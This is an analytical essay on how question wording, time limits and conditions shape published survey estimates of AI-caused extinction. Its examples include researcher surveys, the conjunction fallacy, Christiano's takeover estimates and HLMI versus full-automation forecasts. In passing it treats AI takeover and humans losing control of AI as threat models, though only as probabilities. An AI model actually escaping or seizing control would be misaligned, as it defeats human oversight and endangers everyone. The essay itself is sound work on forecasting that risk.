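Hubinger's claim is stronger. For extinction to have more than a 10% chance within ten years, AI capable of causing it must have more than a 10% chance of arriving in that time, and the harm must follow quickly. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* quotes him as worried about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He said this was happening faster than expected, but he considered the risk from current models low.

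Nanda's figure, as reported, is compatible with dangerous AI arriving in 2030 or in 2090. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate must also accept at least 10% with no deadline, but someone could accept Nanda's and still think the next ten years are almost perfectly safe. Both figures are minimums, so we can't tell from them which of the two men is more worried overall.

Time limits are easily lost or altered in retelling. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has no time limit. The summary above the article puts the risk at more than 10% "this decade," which would leave only about four years. The article itself gives Hubinger's actual wording, "within the next decade." Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher quoted in the same article, spoke of the end of the decade but gave no percentage.

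News should also affect the two estimates differently. If AI progress stalled for five years, Hubinger would have good reason to lower his ten-year figure even if he still thought superintelligence would be uncontrollable, while Nanda could leave an undated figure unchanged. Hubinger's estimate can also be checked in September 2036, whereas an undated estimate has no set date for checking. If people are still around then, that will count only slightly against his estimate, because an event with a chance of a little over 10% usually doesn't happen anyway.

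## Asking about extinction in general or about human inability to control AI

Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, but a government or a terrorist group could also use perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone. The control version of the extinction question therefore covers only some of the outcomes in the general version, so the probability of what it describes can't be higher.

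Researchers gave the control version a higher probability anyway, in both years in which Grace and colleagues asked the two questions:

| Year | Cause named | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | "future AI advances" | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% |
| 2022 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% |
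| 2023 | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% |
| 2023 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% |

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the figure for the control question "weirdly more" than the figure for the general one. The fuller write-up, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), suggests that the difference may be due to noise, since different people answered the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture.

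### Chance and rounding

Noise was a reasonable explanation for the gap in 2022. The means differed by 4.8 points, with a standard error of √(22.1²/149 + 26.2²/162), or about 2.7 points. The difference was therefore 1.75 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time.

The larger 2023 sample makes noise much less plausible. The gap shrank to 3.2 points, but its standard error fell to √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Pooling the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in 600 tries.

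The wording effect is probably bigger than the gap between the two means, because a consistent group should have given the control version a lower mean. If a quarter of the 16.2% came from misuse and other routes that don't involve losing control, the control mean should have been about 12%, and the wording raised it by 7 points rather than 3. In the 2023 researcher survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, though worrying about this kind of misuse isn't the same as expecting it to end humanity.

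The medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the effect of the wording. Grace points out that the median was already close to the divide between those two answers. People favor round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. When the 2023 survey asked about human inability to control AI, 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, which puts the middle respondent just inside the 10% group. In the other two versions, fewer than half did, and the lowest share was 41.2%. If a few respondents in every hundred had answered differently, the medians might have matched.

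Rounding doesn't explain the gap between the means, though, and the high answers differed too. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points in the general version and 29 points in the control version. The bottom of that range can't be above the median or below zero, so the top quarter of answers began no higher than 24% in the general version and no lower than 29% in the control version. At least some of the extra probability therefore came from high estimates. The wording may have barely affected researchers with very low estimates.

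### Naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine

The classic demonstration of this kind of mistake involves a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

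The students saw both descriptions of Linda, whereas each AI researcher saw only one extinction question. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is a closer match. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The earthquake version got 3.1% on average and the plain flood 2.2%. (These are geometric means, which very high answers affect less.)

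Professional forecasters did the same thing. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%.

Using separate groups rules out one misreading as an explanation. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because they saw only one statement. Similarly, respondents to the general extinction question didn't see the version that named loss of control, so they can't have taken "future AI advances" to exclude it just because that version named it.

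AI researchers know more mathematics than most people, but this may not have helped them avoid this error. When Tversky and Kahneman gave separate groups different lists of statements about Linda, doctoral students in decision science at Stanford made the same error as undergraduates who had never studied statistics. Training helped in a different test, where graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements side by side, but 36% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller.

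There is a problem with applying this explanation to AI. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive to a crime made the crime seem more likely when the motive was plausible but not obvious. They suspected a similar limit in one of their forecasting questions, about a 30% drop in American oil consumption. Mentioning a dramatic rise in oil prices increased the average probability estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, perhaps because a drop that big already makes people think of prices. Loss of control is probably the best-known story about how AI could destroy humanity. Many researchers will have thought of it as soon as they read "future AI advances," so naming it shouldn't raise their estimates much.

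Asking about human inability to control AI raised the mean answer only slightly, to 1.2 times the mean for extinction in general, whereas adding an invasion of Poland to the question more than tripled the forecasters' estimate. The comparison is rough because the averages are of different kinds, but the effect is about as large as this explanation would predict. The explanation also predicts a larger effect among researchers who have rarely thought about the dangers of AI. The survey asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so comparing answers to the two versions within each group would test this prediction.

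*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) describes the same tendency more generally. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes," although the two mean the same thing.

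People overestimate a particular possibility when they focus on it, even if they have no reason to take the extra detail as a hint that the researcher thinks it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by letting chance choose the detail, so that participants wouldn't see it as a hint. Participants took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. AI researchers may still have taken the words "human inability to control" as a hint.

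Support theory doesn't fit the extinction questions perfectly. The control version names only one of the ways "future AI advances" could lead to extinction. The theory's standard prediction is that probability estimates for the separate parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, but here a single part received a higher estimate than the whole.

### Taking the loss of control as given

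The grammar of the control question may also mislead people. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" sounds like an established fact, as "human inability to breathe underwater" does. A respondent in a hurry could take that inability for granted and estimate only how likely it is to lead to catastrophe.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest a milder version of this. They think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely it is that both will happen. In their view, the higher, conditional probability comes to mind and raises people's answers, though they doubt that people deliberately answer the wrong question.

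A respondent could also make the opposite mistake and estimate how likely people are to lose control, but forget to consider whether catastrophe would follow. Each reading of the question combines different factors from the formula, which are arrival (a), loss of control (l) and catastrophe (e). The control question has no time limit, so Ana's chance of arrival here is 80%.

| How the respondent reads the control question | What the answer measures | Ana | Ben | Carla |
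| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | a × l × e | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Takes for granted that humans can't control AI if it arrives | a × e | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Takes for granted that AI arrives and humans can't control it | e | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Estimates the loss of control and forgets the harm | a × l | 80% | 10% | 100% |

Ben, the controllability optimist, changes his answer most if he takes the loss of control for granted. It rises from 5% to 50% because the misreading removes his only reason for a low number. If one respondent in 14 shared Ben's views and misread the question this way, and everyone else gave the same answer to both versions, the mean answer to the control question would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole gap. A fairly rare mistake could therefore explain the result, and it would hide the optimism that the question seems designed to measure.

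Some respondents might reasonably give the control question the higher probability. Yann LeCun blamed recent AI incidents on badly designed sandboxes. Someone with a similar outlook might blame an AI catastrophe on people's bad engineering rather than on "AI advances", and so wouldn't see the control question as a narrower version of the general one.

We can't tell from the survey how common each of these readings was. Asking a few dozen respondents to explain in a sentence what they had estimated would have helped a lot.

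### Low answers to the control question

Even if everyone read the question exactly as written, a low answer wouldn't show that the respondent trusts people to control AI, because the respondent might instead doubt that dangerous AI will ever arrive. Dora would answer 5%, like Ben, even if she were certain that people would lose control of such AI if it did arrive.

High answers are a bit more informative than low ones because they imply a useful minimum for each probability being multiplied. Someone who answers 40% must give at least 40% each to arrival, to a loss of control after arrival, and to catastrophe after that, since no factor can be smaller than the product.

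If people answered consistently, subtracting the mean answer to the control question from the mean answer to the general question would give the probability of catastrophe by other routes, such as misuse. In 2023 the result is −3.2%, and a probability can't be negative, so the wording effect is larger than the probability the subtraction was meant to measure.

### The version nobody asked

Grace and colleagues varied two things, the named cause and the time limit, which could have given four versions. They asked three:

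| Cause named | No time limit | Within the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "future AI advances" | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 19.4% | not asked |

Each change can therefore be studied separately, starting from the general version, but not in combination. Comparing the control version with the 100-year version, whose means are 5 points apart, doesn't help because they differ in both cause and time limit.

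The missing version would have had a mean of 17.6% if the time limit had lowered the control mean by the same number of percentage points as it lowered the general mean, or 17.2% if it had lowered both by the same proportion. Both figures are guesses that assume a time limit affects the two questions in much the same way, and there are reasons to doubt that.

If many respondents take it for granted that uncontrollable AI exists, they aren't considering when it will arrive, so a deadline should hardly affect their answers unless they expect the harm to come slowly. Respondents who read the question as written should give a lower answer with a deadline if they expect dangerous AI to arrive late. Ana's answer would fall from 40% to 5%. The missing version could therefore have given some evidence about how people were reading the control question.

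Telling whether the time limit affects the two questions differently would have taken a large sample. With about 660 more answers, as widely spread as those to the control question, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Only a difference of about 3.5 points or more would stand out clearly from chance, and the time limit lowered the mean answer to the general question by only 1.8 points.

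### Extinction or disempowerment

All the versions ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," so researchers can give the same answer while disagreeing about which outcome is more likely. A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 14% to disempowerment without extinction should answer 15%, and so should one who gives 14% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment without extinction.

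Respondents may not add the probability of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the probability of extinction. Extinction comes first in the question and is much easier to picture, so some people may estimate its probability and pay little attention to the rest. Respondents may also interpret "similarly" differently. Suppose AI takes over permanently and treats people well. One researcher might count this because humanity has lost its power for good, while another might exclude it because a comfortable life is nowhere near as bad as extinction. The second researcher would give a lower answer even though both expect the same things from AI.

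The phrase may also affect the general and control questions differently. If people could never again control AI systems more powerful than themselves, humanity would arguably be disempowered already, without any further disaster. For a respondent who sees it this way, a permanent loss of control is almost the same thing as the outcome, and e is close to 100%. The words "future AI advances" don't bring disempowerment to mind in the same way. So the control version may have scored higher partly because it made more people think about the second half of the phrase. (Carla's answer wouldn't change, because she expects people to regain their power.)

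This explanation differs from the conjunction fallacy and would be easy to test. A survey could ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, pairing each outcome with each of the two causes. An overlap between cause and outcome would be the likely explanation if the wording effect appeared only for disempowerment, but it would explain little if the effect were just as strong for extinction.

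People often leave out half the phrase when they summarize the results. Grace described the control question as about "x-risk," short for existential risk, and the general one as about "human extinction," although both questions use exactly the same words for the outcome. A reader commented that the two medians hadn't seemed surprising at first, since x-risk is the broader category, which would have been a good explanation if the questions had differed in this way. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity." That figure is the median from a question that didn't mention control. Gizmodo added loss of control as the cause and left out disempowerment. The median for the question that did mention control was 10%.

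### Other ways to ask about the cause

Asking the same people about both causes avoids some of these problems. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in May 2021, when he sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would leave the future far worse than it might have been. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

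Bensinger's respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so their numbers don't represent AI researchers in general. They were also asked about a future that falls drastically short of its potential, which covers much more than extinction. The survey is still useful because each person gave both numbers and could explain them. One respondent put the risk from too little research at 20% and the risk from AI not doing what was intended at 90%, explaining that research was necessary but that much else would have to go right too. Another answered 73% and 70%, because better research could also fix some dangers that have nothing to do with AI pursuing the wrong goals. Neither cause is simply part of the other, so either can reasonably get the higher number.

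The comments also show how much an answer can depend on how a respondent interprets the cause. One person answered 50% to the question about AI not doing what was intended, but said their answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Their wider reading included futures in which humanity never builds sufficiently advanced AI and so never gets its benefits, which means that doubting such AI will be built raises the answer. Another respondent answered 56% but said their answer to the literal wording would be about 38%. These differences of 35 and 18 points compare with a gap of 3.2 points between the two extinction questions.

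The respondent with the lowest answers in Bensinger's published selection of comments gave 1.9% and 2%. They added that these answers should not be read as doubt that AGI would arrive, which they considered about 94% likely. Without that comment, a reader could easily have thought this person was skeptical about AI's future capabilities.

A survey can also ask for the overall probability of extinction and then for the cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) did this with 241 AI models in November 2026. Each model got the general extinction question word for word, and then had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. The median probability was 10%. Loss of control made up 88% of the choices, competitive pressure 10%, organizational failures 1%, and malicious use almost none.

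These answers provide almost no evidence about researchers' beliefs. The models may be repeating what they learned in training, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their estimates also varied far less than the researchers' answers to the same question. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. The four causes also overlap. For example, the description of competitive pressure includes people ceding control to AI.

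The design itself is promising, because Kauk told the models to suppose that the catastrophe had occurred and then asked for its cause. That removes the question of whether dangerous AI will arrive. The chance of arrival, a, cancels out of the formula, so the share of the risk that comes from loss of control is l × e / [l × e + (1 − l) × m], where m again covers other routes such as misuse.

If m is 5% for both Ana and Ben, Ana, who is sure that people would lose control, would attribute 100% of the risk to loss of control, and Ben would attribute about 53% to it. Asking researchers for these shares could therefore distinguish Ana's view from Ben's, whatever they believed about timing. Kauk asked only for the most likely cause, and both would answer loss of control.

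## Asking respondents to assume that advanced AI arrives

Asking respondents to assume that dangerous AI arrives should remove timing from their answers. It sets the chance of arrival, a(T), to 100%, so someone who doubts that such AI is coming has to say what would happen if it did. Ana's answer therefore rises from 5% to 50%, while Ben's and Carla's stay at 5%.

This kind of question also identifies capability skeptics whose answers don't change with a time limit. Dora, who doubts that dangerous AI will ever arrive, answers 5% with or without a deadline, but 50% if told to assume that it arrives.

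### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

In the 2023 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist when answering a question about its impact "in the long run." Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad "(e.g. human extinction)."

Among the 2,704 people who answered, the median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of them gave it less than 5%, and 62% gave it less than 10%. One in ten gave it 25% or more.

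Ana and Dora would both have answered 50%. So at most about a tenth of the sample can be people like them, who expect disaster if HLMI arrives and give low estimates only because they doubt that it will. Milder capability skeptics could be more common. For example, someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, would answer 10% to this question and 5% to the general extinction question.

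Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost the same question in 2012 and 2013. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, since it only had to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." The mean probability of the worst outcome, which they called "existential catastrophe," was 18% across all 170 responses. Among the 29 responses from the 100 most-cited AI authors, it was 8%, close to the 2023 figure of 9%.

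### Why is the conditional estimate lower?

In 2023, the mean estimate was 9% when the question assumed that HLMI arrives, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question, which made no such assumption. If HLMI were the only possible cause of an AI catastrophe, assuming its arrival should have raised people's estimates, or left them unchanged if they were already sure it would arrive. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap.

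HLMI must master every task, but AI could perhaps destroy humanity without doing so. An AI that could design a plague might still be unable to wire a new house, which respondents expected to be 17 years away. If the plague wiped out humanity, HLMI would never be built, so assuming that HLMI exists also means assuming that humanity survived long enough to build it.

However, this explanation requires AI to be very dangerous in futures without HLMI. Suppose respondents give HLMI a 90% chance of ever arriving. Catastrophes in futures with HLMI contribute 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1 points, so the remaining 8.1 points have to come from the 10% of futures without it. AI would have to cause a catastrophe in 81% of those. That makes sense only for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is the main thing that could stop HLMI from arriving. A few respondents may think so, but it's an odd view to attribute to the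 average researcher.

The words "extremely bad" are also vague. They could cover disasters that the extinction questions leave out, such as a long period of mass suffering from which humanity recovers, which would raise the conditional answers. But someone who expects AI to take over permanently and treat people well should count that as disempowerment in the extinction questions, yet might well call it neutral or even good, which would lower the conditional answers. Because the answers to the different questions were close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" was for extinction or disempowerment. The close answers are weak evidence for this, since the two effects could partly cancel out.

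Offering five boxes may also affect the answers, because people who are unsure of a probability tend to drift toward an even split among the possibilities that a question brings to mind. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Ding and Feldman (2025) give an example in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 1/2. When asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven possibilities and start from 1/7.

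People show the bias even when they have some relevant knowledge. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no outcome and 23% when it suggested a wider set of possibilities. Ding and Feldman repeated most of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans and mostly found the effect again, but weaker. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving each possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little.

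The general extinction question has two possible outcomes, so it should pull answers toward 50%, while the five boxes should pull them toward 20%. A researcher who believes the risk is 5% would therefore overstate it on both questions, but more on the general one.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mix of real support for the event and an even split. With n possibilities and a weight w on the even split, a simple version is:

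Stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

If w is 24% and the average belief is 5.5%, the formula gives 16.2% for the general question and 9% for the five boxes, which match the observed averages. I wouldn't read much into the match, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit two averages. If the formula applied to every respondent, nobody would answer below 12% to the general question, but at least half of them answered 5% or less. So if partition dependence explains the gap, a minority must rely heavily on the even split while most people hardly use it.

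The answers fit that reading. Both questions have a median of 5%, so they differ mostly in their high answers. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question reached up to 70%, so about one respondent in 20 answered 70% or more. Those respondents contribute at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. In the five-box question, someone who gives 70% to the worst outcome has only 30% left for the other four, and may feel that this is too little after seeing the good outcomes listed.

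None of these explanations accounts for the change between surveys. In 2022, the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, only 1.7 points below the mean for the general extinction question. By 2023 it had fallen to 9%, while the general mean had risen slightly. The wording of the extinction question and the five outcomes in the HLMI question hadn't changed, so the format can't fully explain why the gap grew. Part of the growth may be noise, because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022. The 2023 survey also recruited from more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

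The conflict weakens the conclusion about people like Ana and Dora less. An even split across the five boxes would pull their 50% toward 20%, but with a weight of 24% they would still answer about 43%. The even split would need a weight of more than 83% to bring them below 25%. But they could also be missing from the results because someone who thinks HLMI is centuries away may imagine it arriving long after people have learned to control AI.

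### Comparing each respondent's two answers

The survey software gave each respondent the conditional question and one of the three extinction questions. Since 2,704 people answered the conditional question and 2,637 answered an extinction question, at least 2,563 of the 2,778 respondents must have answered both. Researchers can therefore compare two answers from the same person, which they couldn't do with the three extinction questions alone.

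If catastrophe requires HLMI, dividing a person's general estimate by their conditional estimate gives the chance they assign to HLMI ever arriving. For the four imaginary respondents, treating HLMI as the dangerous AI in question, the results would be:

| Respondent | General question | Assuming arrival | First answer divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 100% |
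| Carla | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Dora | 5% | 50% | 10% |

Ben and Dora give the same general estimate but different conditional estimates. If the survey asked the 100-year question instead of the general one, Ana would stand out too, because dividing her 5% by 50% gives a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives within the century.

The averages suggest that many real respondents' general estimate is higher than their conditional one, which would imply a more than 100% chance of HLMI. But a researcher who answered 2% to the general question and 40% to the conditional one would fairly clearly be a capability skeptic, because the known problems with the questions mostly push answers in the opposite direction.

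No one seems to have published a comparison of individual respondents' general and conditional estimates. In their discussion, Grace and colleagues compare the groups' medians and shares. Kauk notes that the survey data are public, so anyone could count how many people with low general estimates gave a much higher conditional one. This would be an easy way to learn more about their reasons.

### How far example odds can move an answer

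The gap between 9% and 16.2% is far smaller than the nearly millionfold drop in college graduates' estimates when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's organizers added example odds to the question.

A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. The median researcher's 5% is 500,000 times the estimate of Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known skeptics, who gave one in 10 million. So the format changed college graduates' answers by about as large a factor as the one separating a typical AI researcher's estimate from Ng's.

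Researchers work with numbers, so their answers probably shift less. Grace and colleagues also report that respondents who had thought more about the subject seemed to give higher estimates, which suggests that more examples wouldn't sharply lower their answers. This evidence is shaky, because the preprint says that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, but it also gives that group's median as 5%, and both figures can't be right. On the extinction questions the difference was modest, with medians of 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less.

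The experiment matters most for very low estimates. Few people have any feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so an estimate may depend on whether the respondent was thinking of coin flips or plane crashes. Someone could therefore give a much lower number than a colleague without being more skeptical about AI's capabilities or more optimistic about control. Müller and Bostrom's survey could not record such small differences because respondents could choose only whole percentages, so someone with Ng's view would have had to pick 0% or 1%.

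### Which AI the question assumes

A respondent can assume that HLMI arrives and still doubt that much more powerful AI will follow. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If only vastly superior AI could overpower humanity, doubts that AI will become that capable would still lower the answers to the conditional question.

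Müller and Bostrom's results show how much this could matter. They asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, as well as about HLMI:

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe, assuming HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
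| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The AGI attendees put the risk three times as high as the most-cited authors did. Beliefs about whether HLMI would arrive can't explain this directly, because everyone had to assume that it would. The most-cited authors were also much less confident that superintelligence would follow, so the difference may not come entirely from greater trust in people's ability to control AI. If every catastrophe required superintelligence within those 30 years, the implied risk once it existed would be about 27% for the AGI attendees and 16% for the most-cited authors. (This is rough, since it divides means by medians.) On that assumption, just over half of the threefold difference, measured as a ratio, comes from beliefs about capability.

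Müller and Bostrom present these answers as being about the impact of superintelligence, although they asked respondents to assume only HLMI. Some respondents may also have had superintelligence in mind, and others may have pictured a machine about as capable as a typical office worker.

### What happens in the ten years after arrival

"In the long run" could mean twenty years or a million. Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method for training AI on human feedback and later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave estimates for the ten years after powerful AI is built. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his estimates from 2023. He put a 20% chance on most humans dying within those ten years, and a 46% chance on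 humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" by the end of them.

The ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, whether that happens in 2030 or 2130. The estimates still mix different kinds of harm. Christiano broke the 46% down into a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. So less than half of his figure is about losing control to AI. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover.

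People often drop the condition when they repeat such figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% in a list of estimates, which it introduces with the researcher survey's mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. The two figures differ in period, outcome and assumptions, although the same text warns that definitions of "doom" vary. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports that Christiano put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at up to 50/50. Its headline says only that he "thinks there's a 50% chance."

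### What society does in the meantime

Someone who assumes that advanced AI arrives still has to guess how hard people will try to control it. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He said the chance would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort, but thought it was quite unclear what "no effort" would mean, since even a company protecting its own product would be making some.

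Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to hold this assumption constant in a survey at Harvard. They gave the audience at a talk by Soares the general extinction question, but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

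It's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the word "unimpeded." Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their added sentence may have raised the estimates, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts everyone's death, and nobody there got the question without the sentence. The audience also answered in a different format, choosing among seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%." If their answers had been spread evenly across the seven ranges, the mean would have been 50% and 57% of people would have chosen 40% or more. The actual figures before the talk were 50.5% and 57%. An audience with sincere but divided opinions could produce the same result, so this doesn't show that people were guessing, but it is a reason not to rely on the 50.5%.

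The added sentence also affects more than one factor in the formula. If nobody restrains the companies, they may build dangerous AI sooner, which raises a(T), and they may take less care, which raises l. A respondent who expects governments to ban the most dangerous research could no longer use that as a reason for a low estimate, but could still doubt that the technology is possible.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues for asking people for several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. Someone might give a high estimate because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. Similarly, two people might both give a low estimate, such as 5%, when the question leaves society's response open. One thinks AI will be easy to control whatever anyone does, while the other expects it to be hard but trusts governments and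 companies to make the effort. Only the second would give a much higher number if told to assume that nobody tries.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to this design. It asked 272 experts to estimate how likely different levels of harm from each risk were over five years, under each of two specified scenarios. Five years is too short to cover most of what the extinction questions ask about, but a survey could use the same method with a period that starts when HLMI arrives.

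## What timeline answers can and cannot explain about risk answers

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave arrival dates as well as risk estimates, which suggests an easy way to separate beliefs about timing from beliefs about control. The chance of catastrophe by time T is the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then, a(T), multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe once it exists. Dividing someone's risk estimate by a(T) should leave only their beliefs about control and harm. Ana and Ben both put the risk over the next 100 years at 5%. Ana gives arrival a 10% chance, so her result is 50%, while Ben gives it 100%, so his is 5%.

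This works for Ana and Ben because the example gives their exact chances of dangerous AI arriving. Real respondents didn't give that chance. They estimated when HLMI or the full automation of labor (FAOL) would become feasible, and the two sets of dates are decades apart.

### HLMI and full automation of labor

FAOL is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is the same idea applied to tasks. Since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI collectively gave it an even chance of being feasible by 2047, while the 774 who answered about FAOL gave it an even chance by 2116.

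The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports them.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
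| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL dates differ, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption." The FAOL question came after several others, about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which existing job would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led people to give later FAOL dates. Some respondents may also have pictured machines actually taking over every job, although the question told them to think about "feasibility, not adoption."

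That last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment," although the survey told respondents to ignore deployment.

The result of the division depends heavily on which definition is used. The mean risk estimate was 14.4% for the next 100 years, a period that ends in 2123 for people answering in 2023. FAOL had roughly even odds of arriving by then. For HLMI, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A single smooth curve of the kind the team used, drawn through those two points, reaches about 95% by 2123. The combined forecast's actual figure for 2123 is probably lower, because it averages many people's curves, including those of people who answered "never."

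| Stand-in for dangerous AI | Chance of arrival by 2123 | 14.4% divided by that chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAOL | about 50% | about 29% |
| HLMI, if the curve reaches 80% | 80% | 18% |
| HLMI, if the curve reaches 95% | 95% | 15% |

So the same risk estimate could mean that researchers see a 29% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI arrives, or about half that.

The HLMI figures can also be checked directly, because the survey asked people to assume that HLMI would exist. Their mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome was then 9%. Dividing 14.4% by a probability can't give that result, since the answer is always at least 14.4%. The two risk questions are worded differently, so this doesn't prove that the 9% is right, but it shows that the division doesn't reproduce the answer people gave when asked.

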